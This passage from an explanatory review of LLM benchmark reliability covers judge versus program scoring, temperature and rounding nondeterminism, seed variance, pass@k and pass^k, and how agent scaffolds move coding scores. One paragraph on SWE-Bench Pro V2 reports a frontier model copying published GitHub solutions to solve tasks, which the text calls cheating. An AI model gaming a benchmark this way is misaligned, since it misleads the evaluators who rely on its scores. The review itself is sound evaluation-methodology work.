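| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

This is strong evidence that conventional scoring can greatly exaggerate sensitivity. The effect also appears in older models, with the judge reducing the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 14.1 to 1.8 points. Sclar and colleagues found their most extreme spreads in the Llama-2 family, so scoring may have contributed to those spreads. Their own results also suggest this, since more than twice as many layout changes had a sizeable effect under their stricter scoring rule.

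However, the multiple-choice comparison changes both the model's output and the rule for marking it. The conventional method uses the probabilities of the answer letters, while the judge reads a written reply. Five of the 12 templates ask for a phrase such as "The answer is [choice]". A model that follows this instruction begins with a word rather than a letter, so the letter probabilities at that point may be a poor guide to the option it would eventually name. Part of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model write an answer, and a simple program reading the same replies might have produced much of the same gain.

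NarrativeQA and MATH allow a cleaner comparison because both methods score written answers. The conventional method for NarrativeQA counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the stored answer is "50 years". The judge made the NarrativeQA rankings more consistent. On MATH, the conventional program simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. Its results were already as stable as the judge's, so a carefully written program can produce stable results without a judge.

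Some sensitivity remained even when people marked the answers. Three students marked one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Across all six benchmarks, 73% of questions had the same result under every template, but on GPQA-Diamond only 52% did. Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence of stability, which seems generous for GPQA-Diamond, where nearly half the questions changed result at least once. Such changes may also help explain why the rank correlation on this benchmark reached only 0.50, because models of similar strength can swap places when a few of the 198 answers change.

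### The template that cut answers off

A single faulty prompt can greatly distort an estimate of prompt sensitivity. The fifth template in Messing's MMLU experiment did not ask for a letter. If he had counted its cut-off answers as wrong, the share of the variance due to prompts would have risen from 2.7% to 70%. If the rest of the variance had stayed the same, the variance due to prompts would have been about 84 times as large.

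Messing kept the answer format the same across the other four templates because changing it might also affect how well a program can read the answers, or even which ability the test measures. In his analysis, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and differences between models accounted for most of the rest.

The 2.7% also applies to an average over four templates, and most published scores use one. In Messing's model, prompt variance is inversely proportional to the number of templates. Using a single template would therefore quadruple it and raise its share to about 10%, which is still far below 70%.

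Scoring with a judge would not have fixed the fifth template's low score. A judge can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form, but many of these responses stopped before reaching any answer.

### Judges are sensitive to their own prompts

A judge's verdicts may also depend on the wording of its instructions. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 25 judges and 880 items, giving each judge the same item under two instructions with the same meaning. One pair was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both requiring a yes or no.

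A judge can also change its verdict when it receives exactly the same prompt twice. The researchers therefore repeated prompts without any change and calculated

effect of rewording = agreement between two wordings − agreement between two identical prompts.

Llama-3-8B, for instance, gave the same rating 100% of the time when the prompt was identical and 66.8% of the time when it was reworded, a drop of 33.2 points. The table gives averages over the judges, excluding cases where a judge's ratings differed on more than 10% of identical prompts.

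| Task | The judge's decision | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Rate a summary from 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Factuality | Decide whether a statement is correct | −5.7 points |
| Preference | Choose the better of two responses | −4.5 points |
| Relevance | Choose the passage that better answers a query | −3.4 points |

Judges from the same company tend to behave alike, so 25 judges provide less evidence than 25 unrelated ones would. After Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for this, only the effects for coherence and factuality were clearly larger than two points, the smallest difference they considered meaningful in practice. Much of the coherence effect comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to give inconsistent ratings. The effect shrank to 7.4 points when the researchers reduced the ratings to "high" and "low".

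The main uncertainty is whether the paired instructions call for the same judgement. The researchers checked the instructions' structure automatically, but no independent person or model compared their meanings. This matters because the researchers had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark, in which one factuality instruction reversed the meaning of the answers.

In a smaller study, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models chose the better of two responses to each of ten questions. Yagubyan ran each of two equivalent prompts 20 times per question. The majority verdict changed with the prompt in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. He had deliberately chosen responses of similar quality, so some of these reversals could be due to chance. If a judge is evenly split, its majority can change from one set of runs to the next even when the prompt stays the same.

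These findings weaken the case for judges less than they might seem to, because the judges in both studies had to form their own opinion. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer and asked only whether the reply matched it, which leaves much less room for interpretation. When they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, every model's average accuracy changed by less than one point. But they did not reword the judge's instructions, so there is still no direct test of whether doing so would change the scores. On open-ended tasks with no stored answer, using a judge to avoid one kind of prompt sensitivity may introduce another. Judges can also disagree with each other, as Messing found on safety items.

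### When the format is part of the task

Lenient scoring is not always the right choice. If a company wants a model to fill in database records, a reply that its software cannot read is useless, however accurate the content. Similarly, in the Brittlebench study, Llama-3.3-70B wrote programs with broken spacing that would not run, but a judge scoring only the meaning might have passed some of them.

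On a test of scientific knowledge, if option C is nitrogen, it hardly matters whether the model writes "C" or "nitrogen". The evaluator has to decide in advance whether following the format is part of the ability being tested. It is often useful to report both the share of replies in the required format and the accuracy of the answers when a more flexible method reads them. A single strict score cannot distinguish a model that knows the chemistry but ignores the format from one that follows the format but gets the chemistry wrong.

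### Telling a parsing failure from a wrong answer

A scoring program that records only 1 or 0 discards the information needed to find scoring mistakes. It should instead record whether each reply was correct, wrong, unreadable, a refusal, cut off at the length limit, or missing because of a technical error.

Bellibatlu and colleagues counted refusals and unreadable replies separately, and their results show why this helps. When Claude Sonnet had to choose between two responses, 43% of its replies were unreadable. The researchers attribute its apparent extreme bias towards the second response to this parsing failure. It appeared to pick the first only 4.5% of the time. The run also stopped after 44 of 260 comparisons because the researchers' API credit ran out.

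A score well below chance suggests that the scoring program is missing answers in the model's replies or that the answer key is wrong. A sharp drop under one template, with normal scores under all the others, is another reason to read the replies.

The most direct check is to save the replies and score them again with a more flexible program or a judge. The model does not run again, so any change in the score must come from the scoring. The evaluator should then read a sample of the replies whose marks changed, because flexible programs make mistakes too. For example, a program that accepts any capital letter might record "A common mistake is to choose oxygen" as answer A.

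If some replies remain unreadable, the evaluator can report how much they could change the score. Suppose a model answers 500 questions, with 300 correct, 150 wrong and 50 unreadable. The score is 60% if the unreadable replies count as wrong, and would be 70% if they all contained correct answers. Leaving them out gives 300/450, or 66.7%, but this assumes the model would have done equally well on those questions. It may have done worse, since hard questions tend to produce long replies, which are more likely to hit the length limit.

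Evaluators need to treat cut-off replies separately. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a program may extract a letter from an incomplete reply and count it as the answer. Many APIs report whether the model stopped by itself or reached the length limit, so evaluators can check every reply. If a reply was cut off before the model reached an answer, no scoring method can recover one, and the evaluator has to raise the limit and run the question again.

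## How far do temperature and repeated runs move scores?

A score can change between two runs even when the evaluator keeps the same prompt and scoring program. Part of this variation is deliberate, because evaluators often let the software choose each token at random. The rest comes from tiny rounding differences in the computation, which remain when the evaluator turns the randomness off.

### How temperature works

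At each step, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the logits into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. It then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. The table shows a made-up case with only three possible tokens, whose logits are 2, 1 and 0.

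| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The formula is undefined at T = 0, so the software takes the most likely token instead, a method called *greedy decoding*. Many evaluators also set top-p, which restricts the random draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to, say, 95%.

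Greedy decoding may not produce the answer a model gives most often when sampled. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. A boy has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents won't sign him up again if the cost per class attended exceeds $10. The task is to find how many classes he can miss. With greedy decoding, the open model Qwen2-7B gave the correct answer, 4, although its calculation made little sense. When it answered the same question 128 times at temperature 1.0, it was wrong 89% of the time.

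### Why answers still change at temperature 0

Greedy decoding would always produce the same text if computers calculated logits exactly, but they round. Many models run in BF16, a number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If the computer starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each result rounds down to 1.

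Graphics processors, the chips that run most language models, split long sums into parts and work on them in parallel. The order of addition depends on the type of processor, the number of processors sharing the model, and the batch size (the number of requests handled at once). An evaluator who uses a company's API usually controls none of these. The company may batch the request with those of other customers, and the mix changes from moment to moment.

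Rounding can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied, but it rarely matters when one is far ahead. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.8% and "have" 43.9%. In another run, "know" had 46.64% and "have" had 46.65%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these shifts in *Beyond Reproducibility* by running four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on MMLU questions, 50 times per configuration, while varying the other questions in the batch. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly moved, but those between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved much more. The formula for temperature explains this, because at temperature 1 a small change in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1−p) times as much, or 0.25 times when p is 0.5 but only 0.01 times when p is 0.99. The shifts were similar across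 models and across four types of processor, so Fu and colleagues suggest that some models are less repeatable than others because their token choices include more near-ties or their answers are longer.

Longer answers are more likely to differ between runs because they have more tokens that could change, and one changed token alters the context for every later one. If rounding changed one token in 10,000, a 200-token answer would stay the same 98% of the time, but a 10,000-token answer would stay the same only 37% of the time.

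Yuan and colleagues measured how this affects accuracy in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, run at temperature 0. They ran each model in 12 configurations that combined two types of processor, two or four processors, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They also compared BF16 with FP32, a much more precise number format. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. AIME 2024 has 30 competition mathematics problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

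| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models, which reason at length before answering, were the least stable on AIME. The standard deviation of 9.15 points in the top row is the most extreme result in the study and amounts to nearly three of the 30 problems. Thirty independent coin flips would produce about the same spread (√(0.5 × 0.5/30) = 9.1 points), yet many evaluators regard this setting as free of randomness. On MATH500, more than 90% of the same model's responses differed somewhere between configurations, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one point. Different chains of reasoning often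 lead to the same answer, and many of the gains and losses cancel out over 500 problems.

Running a model in 32-bit precision (FP32) makes its results almost fully repeatable but doubles the memory and time it needs. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which is almost as repeatable and uses 34% less memory than full FP32. Only people who run the model themselves can choose either option. The study did not include large models.

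The effect of batch size is less clear. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities varied more with small batches than with large ones, while Fu and colleagues found the opposite. They seem to have measured different things. Yuan and colleagues held the batch size fixed and changed the number of processors, whereas Fu and colleagues used a single processor and changed the other questions in the batch. Neither result justifies a general rule about which batch size makes token probabilities vary less.

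### Random seeds and small mathematics tests

Above temperature 0, the software draws tokens with a random number generator, which starts from a number called the *seed*. A new seed gives a new set of draws. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They ran each model with 20 seeds on AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023, which has 40 competition problems.

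The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, and the largest are on the two small tests, AIME and AMC. The upper figure is too high to be a standard deviation. If the random draws for different problems are independent, the true standard deviation of the score on a 30-problem test cannot exceed 9.1 points for any model. In the paper's main results, which use ten seeds, the standard deviations on AIME and AMC reach about 9 points and mostly lie between 3 and 7. The 15 points may be the gap between a model's best and worst seeds. Even a standard deviation of 5 points is large, because researchers often present gains of that size on such tests as progress.

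Scores vary much less between runs on larger tests. On MATH500, most standard deviations in the same results were below 2 points. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in seven models from 2024 or earlier, run at temperature 1.0. The standard deviation between runs was 0.3 to 0.7 points on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and 2.5 to 4.9 points on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval. Having fewer items would by itself make HumanEval scores vary about four times as much. The rest of the difference probably comes from the format, since a program can go wrong in many more ways than a choice among four letters.

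A claimed improvement can disappear when the test is run repeatedly. The developers of Open-RS, a set of three models made by further training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, reported large gains on AIME and other tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged AIME 2024 scores over ten seeds, the original model scored 28.7% and the three new ones 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, differences well within the noise. DeepScaleR, another model built from the same original, scored 37.0%, and its improvement held up.

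The researchers also ran the same models on five computing clusters with different hardware. Scores on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. Each score was an average over several seeds, but some noise would remain. If a single run has a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of five ten-seed averages will typically differ by 4 or 5 points even if hardware has no effect. These results are therefore weaker evidence about hardware than Yuan and colleagues' comparison at temperature 0.

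### Do whole runs go well or badly?

Scores could vary between runs in two ways. Individual items might flip independently between right and wrong, or a whole run might go better or worse than usual, for instance because of a fault at the provider. A long test largely averages out independent flips, but not a shift that affects every item.

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models and, separately, ten reasoning strategies built on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, such as exploring several lines of reasoning and keeping the most promising. It ran each model and each strategy 30 times on six tasks. Differences between whole runs accounted for only 0.6% of the variation in item scores in the comparison of models and 1.2% in the comparison of strategies.

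These figures suggest that answers rarely get better or worse together from one run to the next, but individual answers can still flip and change the score. Those flips fall into the unexplained remainder, which made up 26.7% of the variation for models and 24.8% for strategies. That remainder can affect a comparison on a short test. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of paired runs, so someone who ran each model once would have had roughly a one in eight chance of not seeing o4-mini ahead.

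Potatmitis and colleagues also tried to reduce the noise. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 did not narrow the spread of scores. Clearer prompts and better answer extraction raised the average score, but the scores varied as much as before. Greater reasoning effort used more tokens without making the results reliably better or steadier.

### Coding agents

A coding agent may take dozens of steps on one task, so a small early difference between runs can grow with each step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified. They paired three open models with two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym. Each pair attempted all 500 problems ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend and ten times at temperature 0. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation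 between runs.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
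| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The highest and lowest of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the row and the temperature. A developer who compares one run of an old agent with one run of a new one could therefore see a gain of two or three points when the new agent is no better. Shen and colleagues (2026), whose work the study cites, found a median standard deviation of 1.2 points on the same benchmark, so variation of this size does not seem specific to this set-up.

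The standard deviation was larger at temperature 0 in four of the six rows and the same in the other two. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this is better evidence that temperature 0 didn't reduce the variation between runs than that it increased it.

The ordinary standard error of a single run already includes the noise between runs. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, that standard error is 2.2 points on 500 problems. The standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs accounts for about a quarter of the variance, and the choice of problems accounts for the rest. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, variation between runs accounts for about half.

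Bjarnason and colleagues also located the first token at which two attempts at the same problem differed. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median first difference was at the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0, still within about the first 1% of the attempt. In one pair of attempts at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. The reasoning in both attempts was identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first searched a single file and later inserted the code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the problem. The difference in wording may not have caused everything that followed.

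The study has gaps that matter for current agents. All three models are open, and neither scaffold shortens long records of past steps, which many commercial products do. The researchers expect results to vary more on longer tasks, but they did not test this.

### When temperature changes the average score

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 cut DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4% with nano-agent and by 15.2 points with R2E-Gym. Each average covers ten runs, and the 11-point drop with nano-agent has a standard error of about half a point, so it is too large to be noise. The same change raised Devstral-2's average with nano-agent by 0.3 points, which is well within the noise.

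Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems. They did not test other explanations, such as the model's training having suited it to temperature 1.0. The contrast with Devstral-2 is also less informative than it looks, because that model's temperature changed only from 0.2 to 0. The experiment does not show how Devstral-2 would perform at 1.0. (The large gap between its scores under the two scaffolds is a separate matter, taken up in the next section.)

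Other studies disagree about whether raising or lowering the temperature helps. Song and colleagues found that greedy decoding beat sampling at temperature 1.0 on most of their benchmarks. Meta's Llama-3-8B solved 58.5% of HumanEval with greedy decoding but an average of 31.8% with sampling. It led Yi-1.5-9B by 3.0 points (about five problems) with greedy decoding but trailed it by an average of 4.6 points with sampling. The decoding method mattered much less on multiple-choice questions, where GPT-4-Turbo's two scores were 82.6% and 82.4%.

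Hochlehnert and colleagues found the opposite in small reasoning models, which were generally most accurate at higher temperatures. A model's average varied by up to 15 points as the temperature went from 0 to 1. The two studies may differ because the models in the earlier one were not trained to reason at length.

Using the same temperature for every model may therefore favour some of them. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature for each model and then keeping it fixed across tasks. Developers of the open reasoning models they surveyed followed no common practice, measuring AIME at temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and averaging scores over one to 64 answers per problem.

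Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that scores were more repeatable at low temperatures, unlike the two studies that found no improvement. They ran their models on a single processor with a fixed set of software, which removes several causes of rounding differences. Bjarnason and colleagues ran two models on eight processors and reached the third through a commercial API. A low temperature may therefore make scores somewhat more repeatable for an evaluator with full control of the hardware, but someone testing through an API has less reason to expect this.

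### Success at least once and success every time

An average over runs does not reveal whether an agent solves the same problems each time. To find out, evaluators can compare pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with *pass^k*, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has made m attempts at an item and c of them succeeded, the estimates for that item are

pass@k = 1 − C(m−c, k)/C(m, k)

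pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The evaluator then averages over items. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten attempts. In 6 of these pairs both attempts failed, and in 15 both succeeded. Pass@2 is therefore 1 − 6/45, or 87%, and pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%. With k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate of 60%.

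Bjarnason and colleagues report these results at the recommended temperatures:

| Model and scaffold | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each problem, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 only 0.5%. If it always solved the same 34.4% of problems and failed the rest, its average score, pass@5 and pass^5 would all be 34.4%. The real results lie between these extremes. The agent solves some problems dependably, almost always fails others, and has a moderate chance of solving a large group of them.

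These figures do not measure how much a benchmark score varies from run to run. The widest range among ten single runs in any set-up was 6.0 points, compared with 37.4 points between DeepSWE-preview's pass^5 and pass@5. The paper's summary of its results confusingly gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but that number is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5.

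Pass@5 is relevant when a user can make several attempts and recognise a good one, for example by running reliable tests. Pass^5 suits tasks where each failure is serious. The same issue arises in safety testing, where a model may refuse a harmful request in one run and comply in the next.

### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

Since sampling adds noise, evaluators might be tempted to set the temperature to 0 and run the test once. Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. The variance of a benchmark score is

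(variance between items + average variance within items / K) / n,

where n is the number of items and K is the number of answers per item. Averaging several answers per item shrinks only the second term. Lowering the temperature may simply move variance from the second term to the first, where averaging cannot reduce it.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on half the items and a 30% chance on the other half, for an average of 60%. Each rate is 0.3 away from the average, so the variance between items is 0.3² = 0.09. The variance within an item is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the easier half and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the harder half, an average of 0.15. With one answer per item, the total variance is 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.24.

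If greedy decoding always produces the majority outcome, the model solves every item in the easier half and none in the harder half. The randomness within items disappears, but the variance between items rises to 0.25 and the average score falls to 50%. Averaging the scores of ten sampled answers per item instead gives a total variance of 0.09 + 0.15/10 = 0.105 and leaves the average at 60%.

| Method | Expected score | Variance per item | Standard error on 500 items |
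|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 60% | 0.24 | 2.2 points |
| One greedy answer | 50% | 0.25 | 2.2 points |
| Average of ten sampled answers | 60% | 0.105 | 1.4 points |

Rerunning the same 500 items with greedy decoding would give exactly 50% every time, which would look perfectly stable. But that score would still be ten points away from the model's average at its usual temperature, and it would predict performance on new items no better than a single sampled run.

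The example is simplified, because greedy decoding does not always produce the majority outcome. In the karate problem, greedy decoding gave a correct answer that the model reached in only 11% of sampled attempts. The average can therefore rise or fall, and an evaluator cannot predict the change from the sampled success rates. Miller's argument does not depend on the experiments at temperature 0, but they add a practical objection. Noise within items may remain at that temperature, in which case the evaluator has changed the average without making the score repeatable.

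Averaging also reduces the effect of rounding. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, Yuan and colleagues found that the standard deviation of AIME accuracy across configurations was 9.15 points with one greedy answer per problem, 1.7 points when they averaged 16 sampled answers, and 0.4 points with 64. The comparison is approximate because the sampled tests covered six configurations instead of 12. Yuan and colleagues recommend several sampled runs for evaluators who have the resources, and FP32 for those who rely on a single greedy run.

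For tests where the model answers with a single letter, Miller suggests using the probability of the correct letter as the item's score, which takes less compute than repeated runs. An item the model has a 70% chance of answering correctly scores 0.7. This removes the randomness of the sampled answer from the score without changing the temperature. The method requires access to the model's probabilities and a prompt that makes the model answer immediately, so it does not work for agents or for models that reason first. Temperature 0 is still the right choice when the product will run at that setting, because the score then describes the system people will use.

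## How far does the agent scaffold move scores?

Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 solved an average of 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified over ten runs with nano-agent but only 34.9% with R2E-Gym, a gap far too large to be random variation. In another study, the open model GLM-5.3 solved between 95.6% and 96.6% of a different coding benchmark across three scaffolds. Part of the contrast arises because scaffolds differ in how much they do and how many ways they can fail.

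### How a scaffold affects success

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold into six parts, each with its own job: showing the model its surroundings, managing the context, running the loop of steps, carrying out the model's actions, storing files and other records, and checking the work. A fault in any of these parts can stop a capable model from finishing a task.

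In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) tested some of these parts separately, using a small scaffold with three features they could switch off one at a time: summaries of old steps, a written plan that the model sees at every turn, and a direct list of the available tools. Two open models worked on medical tasks, including 23 questions about long patient histories and 24 insurance and hospital workflows in a web browser. The table gives the score with all three features on and the change in percentage points when one was off, averaged over three runs.

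| Feature switched off | Qwen3.6-35B, histories | Qwen3.6-35B, browser | GPT-OSS-120B, histories | GPT-OSS-120B, browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 44% | 72% | 18% |
| Summaries of old steps | −12 | −39 | +6 | −17 |
| Written plan | −4 | 0 | −1 | −18 |
| Direct list of tools | −14 | 0 | −6 | −15 |

With so few tasks, the smaller changes could be due to chance. The 39-point drop occurred because, without summaries, the record of past steps outgrew the input limit in 67 of Qwen's 72 browser attempts. Wang and colleagues had set this limit low, at 65,536 tokens, so that the summaries would be used. When they ran five widely used scaffolds with the models' full context windows, only 2–5% of attempts involved summarizing. The effect of a context manager can therefore depend heavily on task length.

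The plan affected GPT-OSS-120B's browser score because runs without it ended after a median of 63 turns instead of about 176. Removing the plan made no difference to Qwen's browser score.

The interface for calling tools can cause errors. When the scaffold didn't list the tools directly, the models had to search for a tool and then call it through a special command. They often called the tool by its own name instead, and the scaffold rejected the call. This happened in 95 of Qwen's 96 attempts at a set of clinical calculations, tripling the number of tokens but leaving the score unchanged. Hermes, a widely used scaffold, has a similar search feature. Turning it off raised Qwen's score on 12 browser tasks from 17% to 50%.

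The way the scaffold connects to the model can also affect scores. Epoch AI cites a report from the developer MiniMax that scores on τ-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated user, differed by 23 points between MiniMax's own API implementation and the standard one.

Web access can raise an agent's score by letting it copy published solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revised a benchmark of long programming tasks after a frontier model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those 351 tasks. If one scaffold allows web access and another doesn't, part of the difference in their scores may be due to cheating.

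Time limits and the way evaluators grade unfinished work can change an agent's score. Dan and colleagues gave each agent 50 minutes per task and graded whatever code existed at the deadline. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 of 642 tasks, but its code passed the tests on 65 of those 78. If the evaluators had counted every timeout as a failure, its score would have been about 85% instead of 95%. One of the study's scaffolds, mini-swe-agent, also stops any command after 30 seconds, so a model has to run a slow test suite in the background and check on it later.

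A scaffold can also do so much of the work that the score hardly depends on the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) studied ComtradeBench, where an agent must collect trade records from an unreliable data service, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. The standard scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. On a task with duplicate records, seven models all submitted identical, correct data. When the researchers left these steps to the models, four still scored perfectly, GPT-4o's score fell from 1.0 to 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0. Each model had only five runs, but the difference is too large to be noise.

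Developers sometimes train a model inside a particular scaffold, which might give it an advantage there. DeepSWE-preview allows a partial check because its developers made it by further training Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym. Bjarnason and colleagues tested both models with R2E-Gym and with nano-agent, which neither model was trained with. At temperature 0, the original Qwen3-32B scored 5.9 points higher with R2E-Gym than with nano-agent, while DeepSWE-preview scored 1.2 points lower with R2E-Gym. At its recommended temperature of 1.0, where it does much better overall, DeepSWE-preview scored 3.0 points higher with R2E-Gym. Both figures are below the original model's gain, so there is no sign that training with R2E-Gym gave DeepSWE-preview an advantage in that scaffold. This is only one case, and other models may depend more on the tools they were trained with.

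### Large gaps in published scores

Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moves SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. It considers the scaffold the most important part of the set-up on such benchmarks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects more examples, including some from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on nine benchmarks. The table shows several of these examples. SWE-bench Verified Mini is a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified.

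| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34% (HAL Generalist) | 68% (SWE-Agent) |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12% (HAL Generalist) | 46% (SWE-Agent) |
| Grok 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 58.6% (SWE-agent) | 72–75% (xAI's scaffold) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% (SEAL) | 55.4% (Claude Code) |

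The first two rows compare a general-purpose scaffold with one designed to repair software. Their 34-point gaps are good evidence that an unsuitable scaffold can hide much of a model's ability, but they give little idea of how much scores would differ between two scaffolds a competent evaluator might choose for a coding test. The lower rows are closer to that comparison, and their gaps are smaller.

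Devstral-2's gap is harder to explain, since R2E-Gym is the fuller of the two coding scaffolds and caused no such drop for the other two models. With R2E-Gym at temperature 0, Devstral-2 solved 35.4% of problems in a single attempt but about 60% in at least one of five attempts, so it could evidently solve many of them, though not reliably. Occasional mistakes in the output format could explain this pattern, but so could other faults.

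### Small gaps between established coding scaffolds

Dan and colleagues ran three open models on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, using three scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent gives the model a single tool for running commands, while Pi and OpenCode have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. The spreads in the table come from unrounded scores.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread |
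|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

Each model attempted each task once per scaffold, but comparing results task by task gives fairly precise estimates. GLM-5.3 solved 15 tasks only with mini-swe-agent and 21 only with Pi. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.8 points in Pi's favour to 0.9 points in mini-swe-agent's, which rules out a large effect for this pair of scaffolds. Inkling solved 66 tasks only with OpenCode and 18 only with Pi, a split far too uneven to be due to chance.

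Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a scaffold to help. Kimi K3's failure rate still differed substantially in relative terms, at about 4% with Pi and 2.3% with OpenCode. On the benchmark's harder set of 51 tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 43, 44 and 44 under the three scaffolds, and Kimi K3 solved 45, 41 and 45. These differences are also modest, so the limited room for improvement probably isn't the only reason the scaffolds scored similarly.

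The scaffold had a larger effect on token use for Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million with every scaffold.

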